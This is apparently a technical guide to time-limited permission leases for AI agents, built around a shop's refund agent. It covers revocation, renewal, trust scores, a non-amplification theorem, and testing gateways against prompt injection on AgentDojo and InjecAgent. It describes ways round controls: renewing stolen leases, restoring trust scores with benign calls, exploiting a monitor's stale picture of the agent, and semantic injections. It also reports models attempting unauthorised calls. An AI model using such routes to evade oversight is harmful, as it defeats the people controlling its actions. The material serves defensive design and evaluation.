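In their worked example, a coding agent has to fix a failing build in a public repository, and its session already has untrusted input. Reading the code costs 1.5 units a minute. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so s doubles, and the read permission becomes more expensive too. Both together cost 12 units a minute. An agent that asks for both immediately and keeps them for 20 minutes pays 240 units. An agent that reads for 6 minutes, asks for write access once it has found the fault, and returns both permissions 6 minutes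 later pays 93. (The repeated request raises its price slightly, to 14 units a minute.)

The agent draws on a budget that holds 600 units and refills at 5 a minute. When the budget is empty, the issuer withdraws all access above the agent's baseline. Over eight hours, the agent can use at most 3,000 units unless the owner approves more. That is enough for at most 1,000 minutes of write access to one repository, even at the lowest possible charge per minute. This limit holds even if the charges don't influence the model's behavior.

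All of these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has tested whether models give permissions back when holding them uses up a budget. An attacker could also drain the budget to stop the agent from working. An agent can publish a secret in seconds, so a charge per minute does little against the fastest harms. For irreversible actions, Parkinson and colleagues want a ban or an approval for each use.

The credential behind a lease can also last longer than the lease. GitHub can issue an app a token restricted to named repositories, but the token lasts an hour. An issuer that grants 20 minutes of write access has to cancel that token early, or keep it in a gateway that stops using it after 20 minutes.

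### Renewal as a new decision

By 10:41 the support agent has used all five refunds, and order 4418 still needs one for $80. The agent asks the issuer to renew its lease. If the issuer copies the old lease with new times and a full budget, the agent gets five more refunds, and the $500 the manager approved becomes $1,000 without the manager knowing.

The issuer should instead treat this as a new request. It must check that the ticket is still open and that order 4418 is still on it. The manager approved five refunds, so a sixth needs a new approval. The session has also changed since 10:00, because the agent has spent 40 minutes reading customers' emails. If the request passes these checks, the new lease should cover one call, for one order and at most $80. When a lease expires with unused calls, the next one should allow only that many.

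An issuer that renews a lease whenever the holder signs with the right key has in effect granted one long lease. The thief in the earlier calculation could keep renewing until somebody noticed, and so could a prompt-injected agent, which already holds the key.

*Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes a stricter rule for coding agents. Once a permission has ended, nothing the model writes can restore it. The system needs a fresh event from a source the model doesn't control, such as a new workflow phase or a person's approval. This seems right for refunds too, though a manager asked to approve 96 renewals a day would soon stop reading them. Rules can handle renewals that stay within the original approval, and a person should decide on any request that goes beyond it.

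### Offline verification and revocation

A gateway that verifies leases using only its own configuration can't detect that the manager cancelled one at 10:15. Another system has to send it the cancellation, or it has to check for one. Both require a network connection, which offline verification was meant to avoid.

Niyikiza accepts this consequence. The March draft relies on short lease terms and leaves the revocation of individual tokens to a later document, an omission it describes as deliberate. Anyone who steals a holder's key can do everything the lease permits until it expires. If somebody steals the issuer's key, the operator can remove that key's trust anchor from every gateway, but this also ends every legitimate lease signed with the key.

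Operators who want to cancel one lease have several methods to choose from:

| Method | How the gateway finds out | How long a cancelled lease can still work | If the connection fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expiry alone | It doesn't | Until the lease expires | Current leases keep working |
| Status list | It downloads a signed list every few minutes | Until the next download | It must decide how old a list to accept |
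| Online lookup | It asks the issuer on every call | Calls already in progress | It must refuse every call |
| Pushed signal | The issuer sends it a notice | Until the notice arrives | It may keep accepting the lease until expiry |
| Lease-CAP | The holder must show a recent confirmation from the issuer | Until the last confirmation is too old | Each lease stops when its confirmation is too old |

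If each lease includes its position in the status list, the list needs only one bit per lease, so a million leases fit in 125 kilobytes. Pushed signals are usually faster, but a message can get lost and the gateway may not detect the loss, so leases also need a reasonably short expiry time as a backup.

Lease-CAP, an editor's draft by Sirraya Labs that isn't a W3C standard, requires the agent holding a lease to contact the issuer regularly to keep it active. The issuer replies with a signed confirmation that includes the time. In the draft's example, a lease stays active for 24 hours after each confirmation and then goes stale for five minutes, during which the gateway refuses calls but tells the agent where to get a new confirmation. After that, the lease expires and the agent needs a new lease.

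The issuer refuses to confirm a revoked lease. The lease can therefore remain usable after revocation for at most its 24-hour active period plus a small clock tolerance, unless the issuer has turned on an offline mode that allows longer use. The draft also adds the five-minute grace period to this limit, but it shouldn't, because a lease is stale during that period and can't be used. For the same reason, the grace period doesn't keep an agent working through an outage, and only saves it from having to request a new lease.

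The draft also presents the time limit as protection against a compromised holder, but the limit helps only after somebody has told the issuer about the compromise. The agent gets a confirmation by signing a request with its private key. A thief with the key can do the same, and the issuer has no reason to refuse until it learns of the theft.

The shop's gateway has an easier option. It already updates a shared database before every refund, to count calls against the budget, so it can check for revocation in the same step:

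```sql
UPDATE lease_budget SET calls_taken = calls_taken + 1
  WHERE lease_id = '01a2310c-0100-7c3e-9b41-5f0d8e6a7b21'
    AND calls_taken < 5
    AND revoked_at IS NULL;
```

The manager's software cancels the lease by filling in `revoked_at`. This adds almost no delay and no new dependency, because the gateway already has to refuse refunds when it can't reach the database. For calls that need no budget, such as looking up opening hours, offline verification is still useful and a short expiry is probably enough.

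When agents pass leases to each other, the gateway must check every lease in the chain for revocation, as AgentCap's gateway does, and not only the last one. The issuer may have no record of the payment agent's lease and so be unable to cancel it by its identifier, but it can cancel the support agent's lease, which the payment agent has to present as part of the chain.

### When the task is finished

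If an agent finishes its task at 10:25 but its lease lasts until 11:00, the leftover permission is a risk. Santos-Grueiro calls this "lingering authority" and built a monitor, PORTICO, to remove it. Someone first writes a contract for the task that lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, and which events end each grant.

In one example, a coding agent is adding an optional timeout to one file when it finds that a second file has to change, so it requests access to that file. The contract allows this, so PORTICO gives the agent handles, which are references that work only for reading and writing the second file. When the relevant tests pass, PORTICO removes the handles from the tools that the model can see. If the model uses an old handle, PORTICO refuses the call.

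PORTICO accepts test results only from tests it ran itself. It also accepts events from the workflow software and decisions from a person who has signed in. If the model writes that the subtask is complete, PORTICO only logs the sentence.

Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a version that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. In ten runs, both versions completed the task and stayed within its scope. When the agent tried to reread a file afterwards, PORTICO refused all ten times, while the other version always allowed it. PORTICO also blocked all six scripted attempts to write with an old handle, and the other version allowed them all. The result was the same in six cases where a live model received a malicious instruction to reuse its handle to change files, alter a code repository's settings or contact an outside server.

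The two versions differ only in whether permissions end, so these results were almost certain in advance. They confirm that the mechanism works, but they don't show how often attackers would exploit leftover permissions.

Withdrawing permissions can prevent agents from completing tasks. On tasks that needed temporary permissions, PORTICO completed 161 of 185 runs, compared with 180 for a fixed list of allowed tools. In further runs on real Python projects, it completed 31 of 42, while the version that never withdrew permissions completed all 42. Some contracts ended a permission too early or gave no way to get it back, and some models didn't request it again.

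The shop should therefore choose the closing event carefully. The ticket system could send that event when the manager closes the ticket, as long as the agent can't close tickets itself. Ending the lease after the first successful refund would be too early, because ten orders would remain. If a customer writes back to say that the refund was too small, the agent can request a new lease for that order.

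PORTICO ignores the model's statement that it has finished, whereas Parkinson and colleagues let an agent return a permission at any time. Accepting a return seems safe, since the worst result is unfinished work. But the shop can't rely on agents to return permissions, because an agent under an attacker's influence has no reason to do so.

After a permission ends, the model also retains what it has already read, so the issuer still has to count that material when it checks for forbidden combinations.

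### Changed tasks, withdrawn approvals and takeovers

Suppose the manager decides at 10:30 to send replacement goods instead of refunds and edits the ticket. The lease still allows refunds, because it limits only order numbers and amounts. The ticket system has to notify the issuer of the change. The issuer should then cancel the lease and wait for a request that matches the new task.

If the manager withdraws the approval, the shop can cancel the lease in the database immediately. A refund may be in progress then, but both operations have to change the same row, so one always comes first. If the cancellation comes first, the gateway refuses the refund. If the refund comes first, the money may already be on its way, and the manager should see this on the screen instead of a message that everything has stopped. PORTICO's guarantee depends on the same kind of ordering, so PORTICO must handle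 calls one at a time or check the handle again immediately before the action.

An employee may also take over the conversation from the agent. Wang and colleagues make takeover one of the possible results of checking a tool call, along with executing it, refusing it and putting it on hold. If the employee starts while the agent still has its lease, both may refund the same customer. The shop should cancel the lease, find out what happened to any call still waiting for a reply, and only then give the employee the refund button.

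Some jobs take longer than the lease that started them. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, a job had expired by the time its computation finished, and the system required the result to go through admission again before anyone could use it. Such jobs are rare in a shop but common in an engineering company. A simulation that starts at 10:50 under an hour-long lease may finish at 14:00, when the design it tested is no longer current.

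A milder response to a doubtful sign is sometimes better than cancelling the lease. Tallam lists six responses between allowing and refusing an action, including pausing the agent, narrowing its permissions and asking a person. If an employee opens the conversation only to read it, a pause is enough. If one of the eleven customers sent a false damage report, the issuer can replace the lease with one that covers the other ten orders.

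### Falling trust scores

AgentCap can also end permissions when an agent's trust score falls. Three denials or anomalous calls in a row lower a new agent's score from 0.8 to 0.274. By default, the agent loses write permission after the second and is left in a sandbox with no permissions after the third.

The shop's agent was already denied once, at 10:20, when it requested a lease to send $3,850. If the shop also counts the gateway's refusal at 10:21 as a denial, the agent loses its refund lease then, 39 minutes early. This would stop the undeserved $90 refund on order 4415 if the agent hadn't made it yet, but it would also stop every honest refund, and an employee would have to handle the remaining customers.

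Suresh and Gao tried 23 combinations of settings, which sent the agent into the sandbox after 1 to 10 anomalies. The one legitimate request in each trial still succeeded, but a single request gives little evidence of how many honest agents would lose their permissions over a month of ordinary mistakes.

The score also recovers with normal calls. After two denials, a new agent needs 111 normal calls to get back to 0.8, so a patient attacker could restore the score by having the agent look up 111 delivery dates. The score will catch a clumsy attack or a confused model, but the lease still has to set the hard limits.

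### When the agent itself changes

A lease names a key, but the software that uses the key can change while the lease is valid. The operator may switch to a new model, or the agent may save text from an email in its memory and follow it as a rule for the rest of the day. The gateway doesn't detect these changes because the key stays the same.

*Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* sets out a formal model for such cases. It separates whether a permission survives a change from how much the agent may do afterwards, and it gives a six-part list of changes to watch for:

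| What changes | Example in the shop | Usual response |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's control state | A new model, prompt or saved memory | Check the agent again |
| Its capabilities | A new tool, or a new version of the refund tool | Recalculate what it can do |
| Delegation | The support agent starts using a payment agent | Give the helper a narrower lease |
| The task or its phase | The agent moves from drafting refunds to paying them | Grant permissions for each phase separately |
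| What it trusts | Text from an email becomes a standing instruction | Record the source and review before serious actions |
| Enforcement | Somebody turns off logging or approvals | Refuse calls until someone outside the agent fixes it |

When the user grants the permission, the system fixes a transition envelope and a ceiling. The transition envelope lists the kinds of change after which the permission stays valid. If any other kind of change occurs, the system suspends the permission before the agent's next action, even if that action would be harmless. The ceiling is the set of effects that the agent may ever have under this permission, and only a new decision by the user can raise it.

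The agent's active authority can always shrink, but it can grow only if the evidence meets conditions fixed in advance, and the system caps it at the ceiling. The shop might set a ceiling of $100 per refund but start at $20, and allow more after the agent has handled ten refunds without a complaint. If the operator changes the model at 10:30 and the envelope doesn't include model changes, the lease stops working, even though its limits haven't changed.

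The main result is a non-amplification theorem. No change to the agent can produce a protected effect outside the ceilings that users have granted. For one action under one permission, the argument is a chain of inclusions:

```
actual effects ⊆ requested effects ⊆ active authority ⊆ ceiling
```

The last step holds because the system always cuts authority back to the ceiling. The second holds because the monitor, which plays the part of the gateway here, admits an action only if its requested effects are within the active authority. The first is the difficult one, since a tool may do more than the request describes. The full version of the theorem, which also covers delegation, needs six assumptions:

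- Every protected effect goes through the monitor.
- The monitor's picture of the agent never underestimates what the agent can do under its lease.
- The monitor admits an action only if all of its checks pass.
- An agent that passes on a lease can only narrow it, and the chain is finite.
- Nothing the agent does can change the monitor, its records or its log.
- Each action relies on one lease, so the agent can't combine two leases to justify something that neither allows.

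The second assumption is the easiest to break by accident. Suppose a coding agent may run tests on its own machine but has no network access. The program that runs the agent reloads its settings and starts sending test output to an outside server, but nobody updates the monitor. When the agent asks to run the tests, the monitor approves the request as local testing, which the lease allows, and data leaves the machine. The agent can repeat this without limit because the monitor is correctly applying its rules to outdated information about the agent.

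A list of permitted changes can fail in a related way. Adding a software library and editing a configuration file may each be harmless, but together they may open a connection to the network. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* treats this as the model's main open problem and recommends recalculating what the agent can do before each action, instead of relying on the list alone.

The theorem doesn't cover flows of information. An agent could read a secret under one lease and send it out in a message under another, and both actions would be within their ceilings. The theorem also doesn't show that the user would accept the changed agent. A ceiling of $100 still allows eleven undeserved refunds of $100 if the budget is large enough, and the theorem doesn't help choose the ceiling.

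If the agent can produce evidence of its own good behaviour, an attacker who controls the agent can produce it too, so the only guaranteed limit is the highest one that such evidence can unlock. The shop might raise the active limit from $20 to $100 after ten refunds without a complaint, but it should assume that an attacker can get to $100. For a tighter guarantee, the increase has to depend on something outside the agent's control, such as a manager's signature. AgentCap's trust score has the same weakness, because the agent's own calls restore the score.

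The shop also has to detect the changes. It could put a hash of the agent's entire state in the lease, but then the lease would end whenever the agent saved a note. A hash of the tool list alone would miss a new model or a poisoned memory. For a one-hour lease, the simplest approach is probably to freeze the model version, the prompt and the tools, turn off long-term memory, and issue a new lease after any update. This won't work for an agent that is supposed to learn on the job for weeks, which is the case the formal model was written for. Nobody has yet measured how often such changes lead to unauthorised effects, or how often harmless updates would suspend a permission.

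## Testing a lease validator and reading the results

The shop's gateway should allow the $60 refund on order 4412 and deny the $3,850 payment. A gateway that checked only the tool's name would get both right, so the shop needs more tests. It should test each check alone, then the properties that must hold for any delegation chain, then the whole policy, and finally the full agent, both under attack and on its ordinary tasks.

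### Testing each check alone

The simplest method is to start with a call that passes every check and change one thing. The tester should also confirm that the gateway gives the expected reason for denying the call. If a test lease names the wrong recipient and has also expired, the gateway will deny it because it has expired, even if nobody wrote the recipient check.

Each of these tests needs a partner that must pass:

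| Check | Must fail | Must pass |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | One cent above $100 | Exactly $100 |
| Order | 4421 | 4420 |
| Arguments | One missing or one extra | The four in the lease |
| Recipient | A lease for another shop's gateway | A lease for this gateway |
| Expiry | A call at 11:00:00 | A call at 10:59:59 |
| Proof | The same proof sent twice | A new proof for each call |
| Budget | The sixth refund | The fifth refund |
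| Budget database | A refund while the database is down | The same refund once it is back |

*Deny Without Disabling* (Zhang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives a system a point only if it blocks a prohibited use and also completes a matching use that the task requires. In the paper's tests, a reviewer that judged content by its type withheld most of the prohibited values but never scored a point, because it withheld the required ones too. Tying each permission to a specific object and enforcing it in code raised the score to about 99%.

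Most of the prohibited calls should use a permitted tool, as *AgentPolicyForge* (2026) requires for all its violating test cases. The $3,850 payment fails because of the tool's name, so testing the limit on the amount requires a call such as a $3,850 refund.

Mellafe Zuvic tested ScopeGate with 48 fixed cases, including altered spellings, wrong data types, changed tool names, odd amounts and missing reference numbers. The current version denies all 48, but this is weaker evidence than a perfect score on new cases would be, because the developer used these same cases to find and correct the NaN fault in the early prototype.

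Fixed test cases don't change after a denial, so Mellafe Zuvic also had a language model, GLM-5.2, make 40 attempts and gave it ScopeGate's reason after each denial. The model produced 29 unauthorised calls, and ScopeGate denied them all. Of the other 11 attempts, nine were malformed and two were harmless calls that ScopeGate allowed. In a separate test, ScopeGate allowed all ten harmless calls that two other models made.

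### What zero failures in 29 attempts supports

Suppose each attempt had the same independent chance p of getting through. The chance that all 29 fail is then (1 − p)^29, and the 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this 5%:

```
(1 − p)^29 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/29) ≈ 0.098
```

The result is therefore compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%. Dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives nearly the same answer. A tester would need 299 attempts without a failure to support a rate below 1%, and nearly 3,000 to support a rate below 0.1%. By the same calculation, ten harmless calls without a wrong denial are compatible with a wrong-denial rate of up to 26%.

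Even the 10% bound is too generous, because the attempts weren't independent. The attacking model used each refusal to choose its next call, so it may have spent many attempts on variations of one idea, and a different attacker would choose different calls.

ScopeGate is also deterministic, so it always returns the same answer for the same call in the same context. An attacker who finds one unauthorised call that passes can use it every time. Repeating a test therefore reveals almost nothing, so a new kind of test is much more useful.

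Mellafe Zuvic's comparison of 27 models measures how often a model attempts an unauthorised call when the injected instruction looks like part of its task. The average was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models. These attempts took place in a sandbox that blocked real effects, so the rates indicate how often a gateway would have to intervene, but not how often it would fail.

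### Properties that must hold for any chain

Nobody can write a test by hand for every way of narrowing a lease. In property-based testing, a program instead generates thousands of chains and calls, and checks rules that must hold for all of them. For the refund lease, the rules could be:

- If the gateway accepts a call, every lease in the chain allows that call.
- If somebody removes, alters or reorders a lease in the chain but keeps the original proof, the gateway denies the call.
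- If the issuer revokes any lease in the chain, the gateway denies the call.
- All leases derived from the refund lease allow five refunds in total, however many calls arrive at once.

To test the first rule, the shop needs a second, simpler program that checks the call against each lease separately, without comparing leases. If the gateway accepts a call that this program rejects, the gateway's comparison of limits is probably faulty.

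If the generator creates leases at random, they will rarely fit together, so the gateway will reject nearly every chain and the first rule will hold without being tested. It is better to copy the parent lease and change one limit slightly. The tester should also record how many chains the gateway accepts.

For simple rules, a solver (a program that decides logical formulas) can check every possible value instead of a sample. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses one whenever a language model updates an agent's policy. The system automatically applies updates that only narrow the policy and asks for approval of those that expand it. A tester should include an update that swaps one permitted order for another. The solver should treat this update as an expansion because it permits a new order, even though the number of permitted orders stays the same.

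Suresh and Gao tested delegation in AgentCap with individual examples. AgentCap rejected all nine attempts to widen a lease or reuse it in an unrelated session.

### Analysing the policy as a whole

A gateway can enforce a bad policy perfectly. AgentCap's policy analyser looks for dangerous combinations that an agent could obtain, and for legitimate work that the rules make impossible. The `delete_customer` permission that no agent could obtain is an example of the second problem. The shop could create a similar conflict with these rules:

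```
grant read_customer {
  deny_groups: [customer_data]
  ...
}
grant close_account {
  requires: [read_customer]
  deny_groups: [destructive]
  ...
}
deny_combination no_read_and_destroy {
  customer_data + destructive
}
```

An agent must hold `read_customer` before it can get `close_account`, but the last rule forbids holding both, so a test of `close_account` would end in a denial. Each rule looks sensible alone, and a tester might think the denial means the policy is working as intended.

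Suresh and Gao corrected a similar conflict in their banking policy. The analyser then classified all 55 pairs of its 11 permissions and found nine that the policy prohibited. It found no way for an agent to hold both access to sensitive data and an outside channel, and it confirmed that an agent could get the permissions for all six declared workflows.

However, AgentCap handles combinations in pairs. If a policy forbids three groups together, the compiler bans every pair of them. Parkinson and colleagues' three-property rule allows any two of the properties, so it would become much stricter than they intended.

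*Sapien* (2026) describes a stricter test, which assumes that a hijacked agent can make any sequence of calls the policy allows, so the result doesn't depend on whether a particular email can hijack a particular model. On 949 attacks from the AgentDojo benchmark, Sapien's policies blocked 93.2% to 95.2%, depending on the model, while plain lists of permitted tools blocked 82.7% to 86.8%.

About 82% of the attacks that Sapien didn't block were semantic, and most of these worked through content that the agent writes, such as the text of a message. Another 16% used broad read permissions, and the remaining 2% were due to mistakes in the policies. In one case, a rule misnamed a parameter and left the real one unrestricted. Comparing the rule with the tool's schema would have revealed the mistake. Under the closed-world rule in Niyikiza's draft, the same mistake would block every call, so somebody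 would notice it quickly.

### Testing the full agent

The shop should first confirm that the agent's actions reach the gateway. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) compares a control's decision log with a record of what the operating system observed. Before each run, its program sends a call that the policy must deny, and continues only if the control refuses and logs it. Without this step, a gateway that was still starting up would appear to have a permanent gap.

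One of Toyoda and colleagues' setups combined the agent's own permission checks with a gateway from Microsoft's toolkit. These controls checked every tool call, but eight of the 15 test actions, including direct network connections and file writes, took effect without any check. The researchers measure only whether an action reaches a control, so a "checked" action may still get the wrong decision.

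The tester also has to measure what happened, not just what the gateway decided. In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) took their results from saved files and received requests instead of the controls' logs. A strict sandbox prevented all the harm they looked for, but the agent completed only 6 of 8 ordinary runs in one set of tests and 12 of 24 in another. When they added a component that could make approved uploads, it also delivered secrets to the approved address.

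The shop should therefore read the refunds from the payment system after each test. It should also compare results task by task, because Singh and Srinivasa found that the number of completed tasks can be the same even when different legitimate requests are refused.

### AgentCap's results

AgentDojo simulates office software, a bank, a travel service and Slack. It combines ordinary tasks with attacks hidden in text that the agent reads. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains that ordinary code then inspects the simulated system to see, for example, whether money moved. InjecAgent, an older benchmark, covers 17 user tools and 62 attacker tools, according to *NOMOS* (2026).

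Suresh and Gao ran all 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked cases in AgentDojo, and all 1,054 attacked cases in InjecAgent. They built another 51 ordinary cases from InjecAgent's user tasks. Each figure comes from a single run:

| Benchmark and model | Attack success, without and with AgentCap | User's task completed under attack, without and with AgentCap | Loss on ordinary tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
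| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63%, 5.09% | 73.61%, 74.88% | 3.1 points |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23%, 0% | 75.68%, 75.04% | 7.2 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24%, 8.63% | 74.10%, 62.24% | 11.7 points |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95%, 0% | 72.96%, 65.37% | 5.9 points |

The drop in attack success on AgentDojo is much too large to be chance. The losses on ordinary tasks are less certain, because 3.1 points is only three tasks out of 97 and 7.2 points is seven. A second run could easily change either count by a task or two. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) repeated each AgentDojo configuration five times, which is better practice.

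The 949 attacked cases also aren't independent, because they reuse the same 97 tasks and a limited set of attack goals. Zero successes in 949 independent cases would put an upper bound of 0.3% on the success rate, but that is too optimistic here. The runs with and without a control are also paired, since both use the same tasks and goals, as *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) notes for its own AgentDojo runs. A tester should therefore compare them case by case. The tester can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole tasks, much as Zhang and colleagues resample whole scenarios.

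Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o only required the agent to write a particular text, which a check on tool calls can't prevent. The others used unprotected arguments or unlabelled fields. Those are gaps in the policy, and changing the model doesn't close them. GPT-5.4's zero therefore shows only that none of its calls in this run exploited a gap.

Suresh and Gao's frozen policies included no rules against particular attack texts, so the policies weren't fitted to the attacks. But Suresh and Gao worked from the benchmark's own task descriptions, so they knew every ordinary task in advance, while a shop doesn't know next month's tickets. The results show how well AgentCap enforces a policy that fits known tasks, but not how often it would block new legitimate work or how much looser a policy for unknown tasks would have to be. The shop could get a fairer estimate by writing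 its policy from half of its old tickets and testing it on the other half.

A smaller experiment tested what AgentCap's extra conditions add by comparing it with a version that had only a time limit and a call budget. AgentCap completed the intended work and blocked all three malicious calls. The other version admitted eight calls before its budget ran out.

The checks are fast. Over 10,000 repetitions, Suresh and Gao measured a median time of 0.067 milliseconds to issue a token, 0.080 to verify one and 0.151 to verify a chain of three handovers. Every operation they measured had a median below 0.2 milliseconds. In the shop, the shared budget database will probably take longer than the cryptography, and a manager's approval will take far longer than both. The shop should also measure the slowest 1% of calls, because the median doesn't show how long those take.

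### Progent and the independent tests

With GPT-4o on AgentDojo, Suresh and Gao found that Progent completed 68.04% of ordinary tasks and 59.64% of tasks under attack. AgentCap completed 78.35% and 74.88%, and attacks on it succeeded less often. The comparison is uneven because Progent's model had to write each policy during the task, while AgentCap's developers had read the descriptions of all the tasks beforehand.

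Shi and colleagues report that, in their own tests, Progent cut attack success from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on Agent Security Bench. These tests assumed that the user approves every expansion of the policy, so the results already account for users who approve out of habit. When a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to zero. Only 6% of updates were expansions that would need approval.

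Other researchers have since tested Progent in harder or different conditions. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) used a small open model and part of AgentDojo, and averaged three runs. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite each attack over six rounds, based only on whether earlier versions had succeeded. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) introduced 60 open-ended tasks in which the agent has to change its plan as it learns more.

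| Test of Progent | Attack success, without and with Progent | Cost in completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Narisetty and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | 25.8%, 4.2% | From 45.2% to 27.1% under attack |
| Ma and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini, rewritten attacks | 52.4%, 7.7% | Up to 7 points on ordinary tasks, across models |
| Li and colleagues, GPT-4o, open-ended tasks | 37.80%, 1.69% | From 53.33% to 6.67% on ordinary tasks |

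Progent's protection held up fairly well in all three. By comparison, PIGuard, a filter designed to detect injected text, blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini in the tests by Ma and colleagues but let 28% of the rewritten ones succeed. Narisetty and colleagues also attacked the model that writes Progent's policies, succeeding in only 2.6% of cases. They suspect that disguising the instruction for that model also made it less persuasive to the agent, so the attack may have been weak.

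Progent's effect on ordinary work is more worrying. On the open-ended tasks, GPT-4o completed 32 of 60 without Progent and 4 with it. Li and colleagues found that Progent had trouble choosing the right permissions from a larger set of tools, and that its mistakes accumulated over long tasks. AgentDojo hardly tests for this problem, because only 6 of its 97 tasks require planning during the run.

A request such as "deal with this morning's complaints" is closer to the open-ended tasks, which are also riskier. With no defence, the fixed attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini in 87.5% of cases where the user let the content determine the action, compared with 63.9% and 43.3% in the two groups of tasks where the user named the action. AgentCap's modest losses on AgentDojo may therefore not carry over to a real support desk. Nobody seems to have published an independent replication of AgentCap's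 or ScopeGate's results yet.

### Signs of failure in use

Once the gateway is running, the shop should match the gateway's log against the payment system's own list of refunds every day. The payment system's list includes refunds that bypassed the gateway, which the log omits.

Wrong denials are harder to count, since a denial looks the same in the log whether or not it was right. If an employee later made a refund by hand that the gateway had denied, the gateway may have been wrong. Some of these denials will have been correct because the refund needed a person's judgment, so somebody should read a sample.

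Approvals given by habit also look like considered ones. The time each decision takes reveals more than the approval rate, since nobody can read a list of eleven orders in two seconds. The shop could occasionally show the manager a test request that deserves a refusal, and have the issuer ignore the answer.

Unused permissions accumulate unnoticed. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's analysis in which accounts used only 1% of their permissions. Repeated requests for the same extra permission suggest that the agent has too few. Parkinson and colleagues advise the owner to consider adding such a permission to the agent's normal set, but the shop should first check that an attacker isn't behind the requests.

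The shop could review these measures every week, and the first three every day:

| Log or measure | What it may reveal |
|---|---|
| Refunds in the payment system with no matching gateway decision | A route around the gateway |
| One test call that must fail and one that must pass | A check that has stopped running, or a gateway that blocks everything |
| Refunds allowed while the policy or budget database was unavailable | A gateway that doesn't fail closed |
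| Denials by reason, including reasons that never appear | A missing check, or wrong denials after a tool update |
| Denied refunds that employees later made by hand | Wrong denials |
| Approval rate, time per decision and answers to test requests | Approvals given by habit |
| Repeated requests for the same extra permission | Leases that are too narrow, or an attack |
| Share of permitted orders and calls that agents actually use | Leases that are too wide |
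| Leases with an empty rule set or the longest permitted lifetime | Developers working around the limits |
| Time taken by the slowest 1% of checks | Delays that may lead teams to bypass the gateway |
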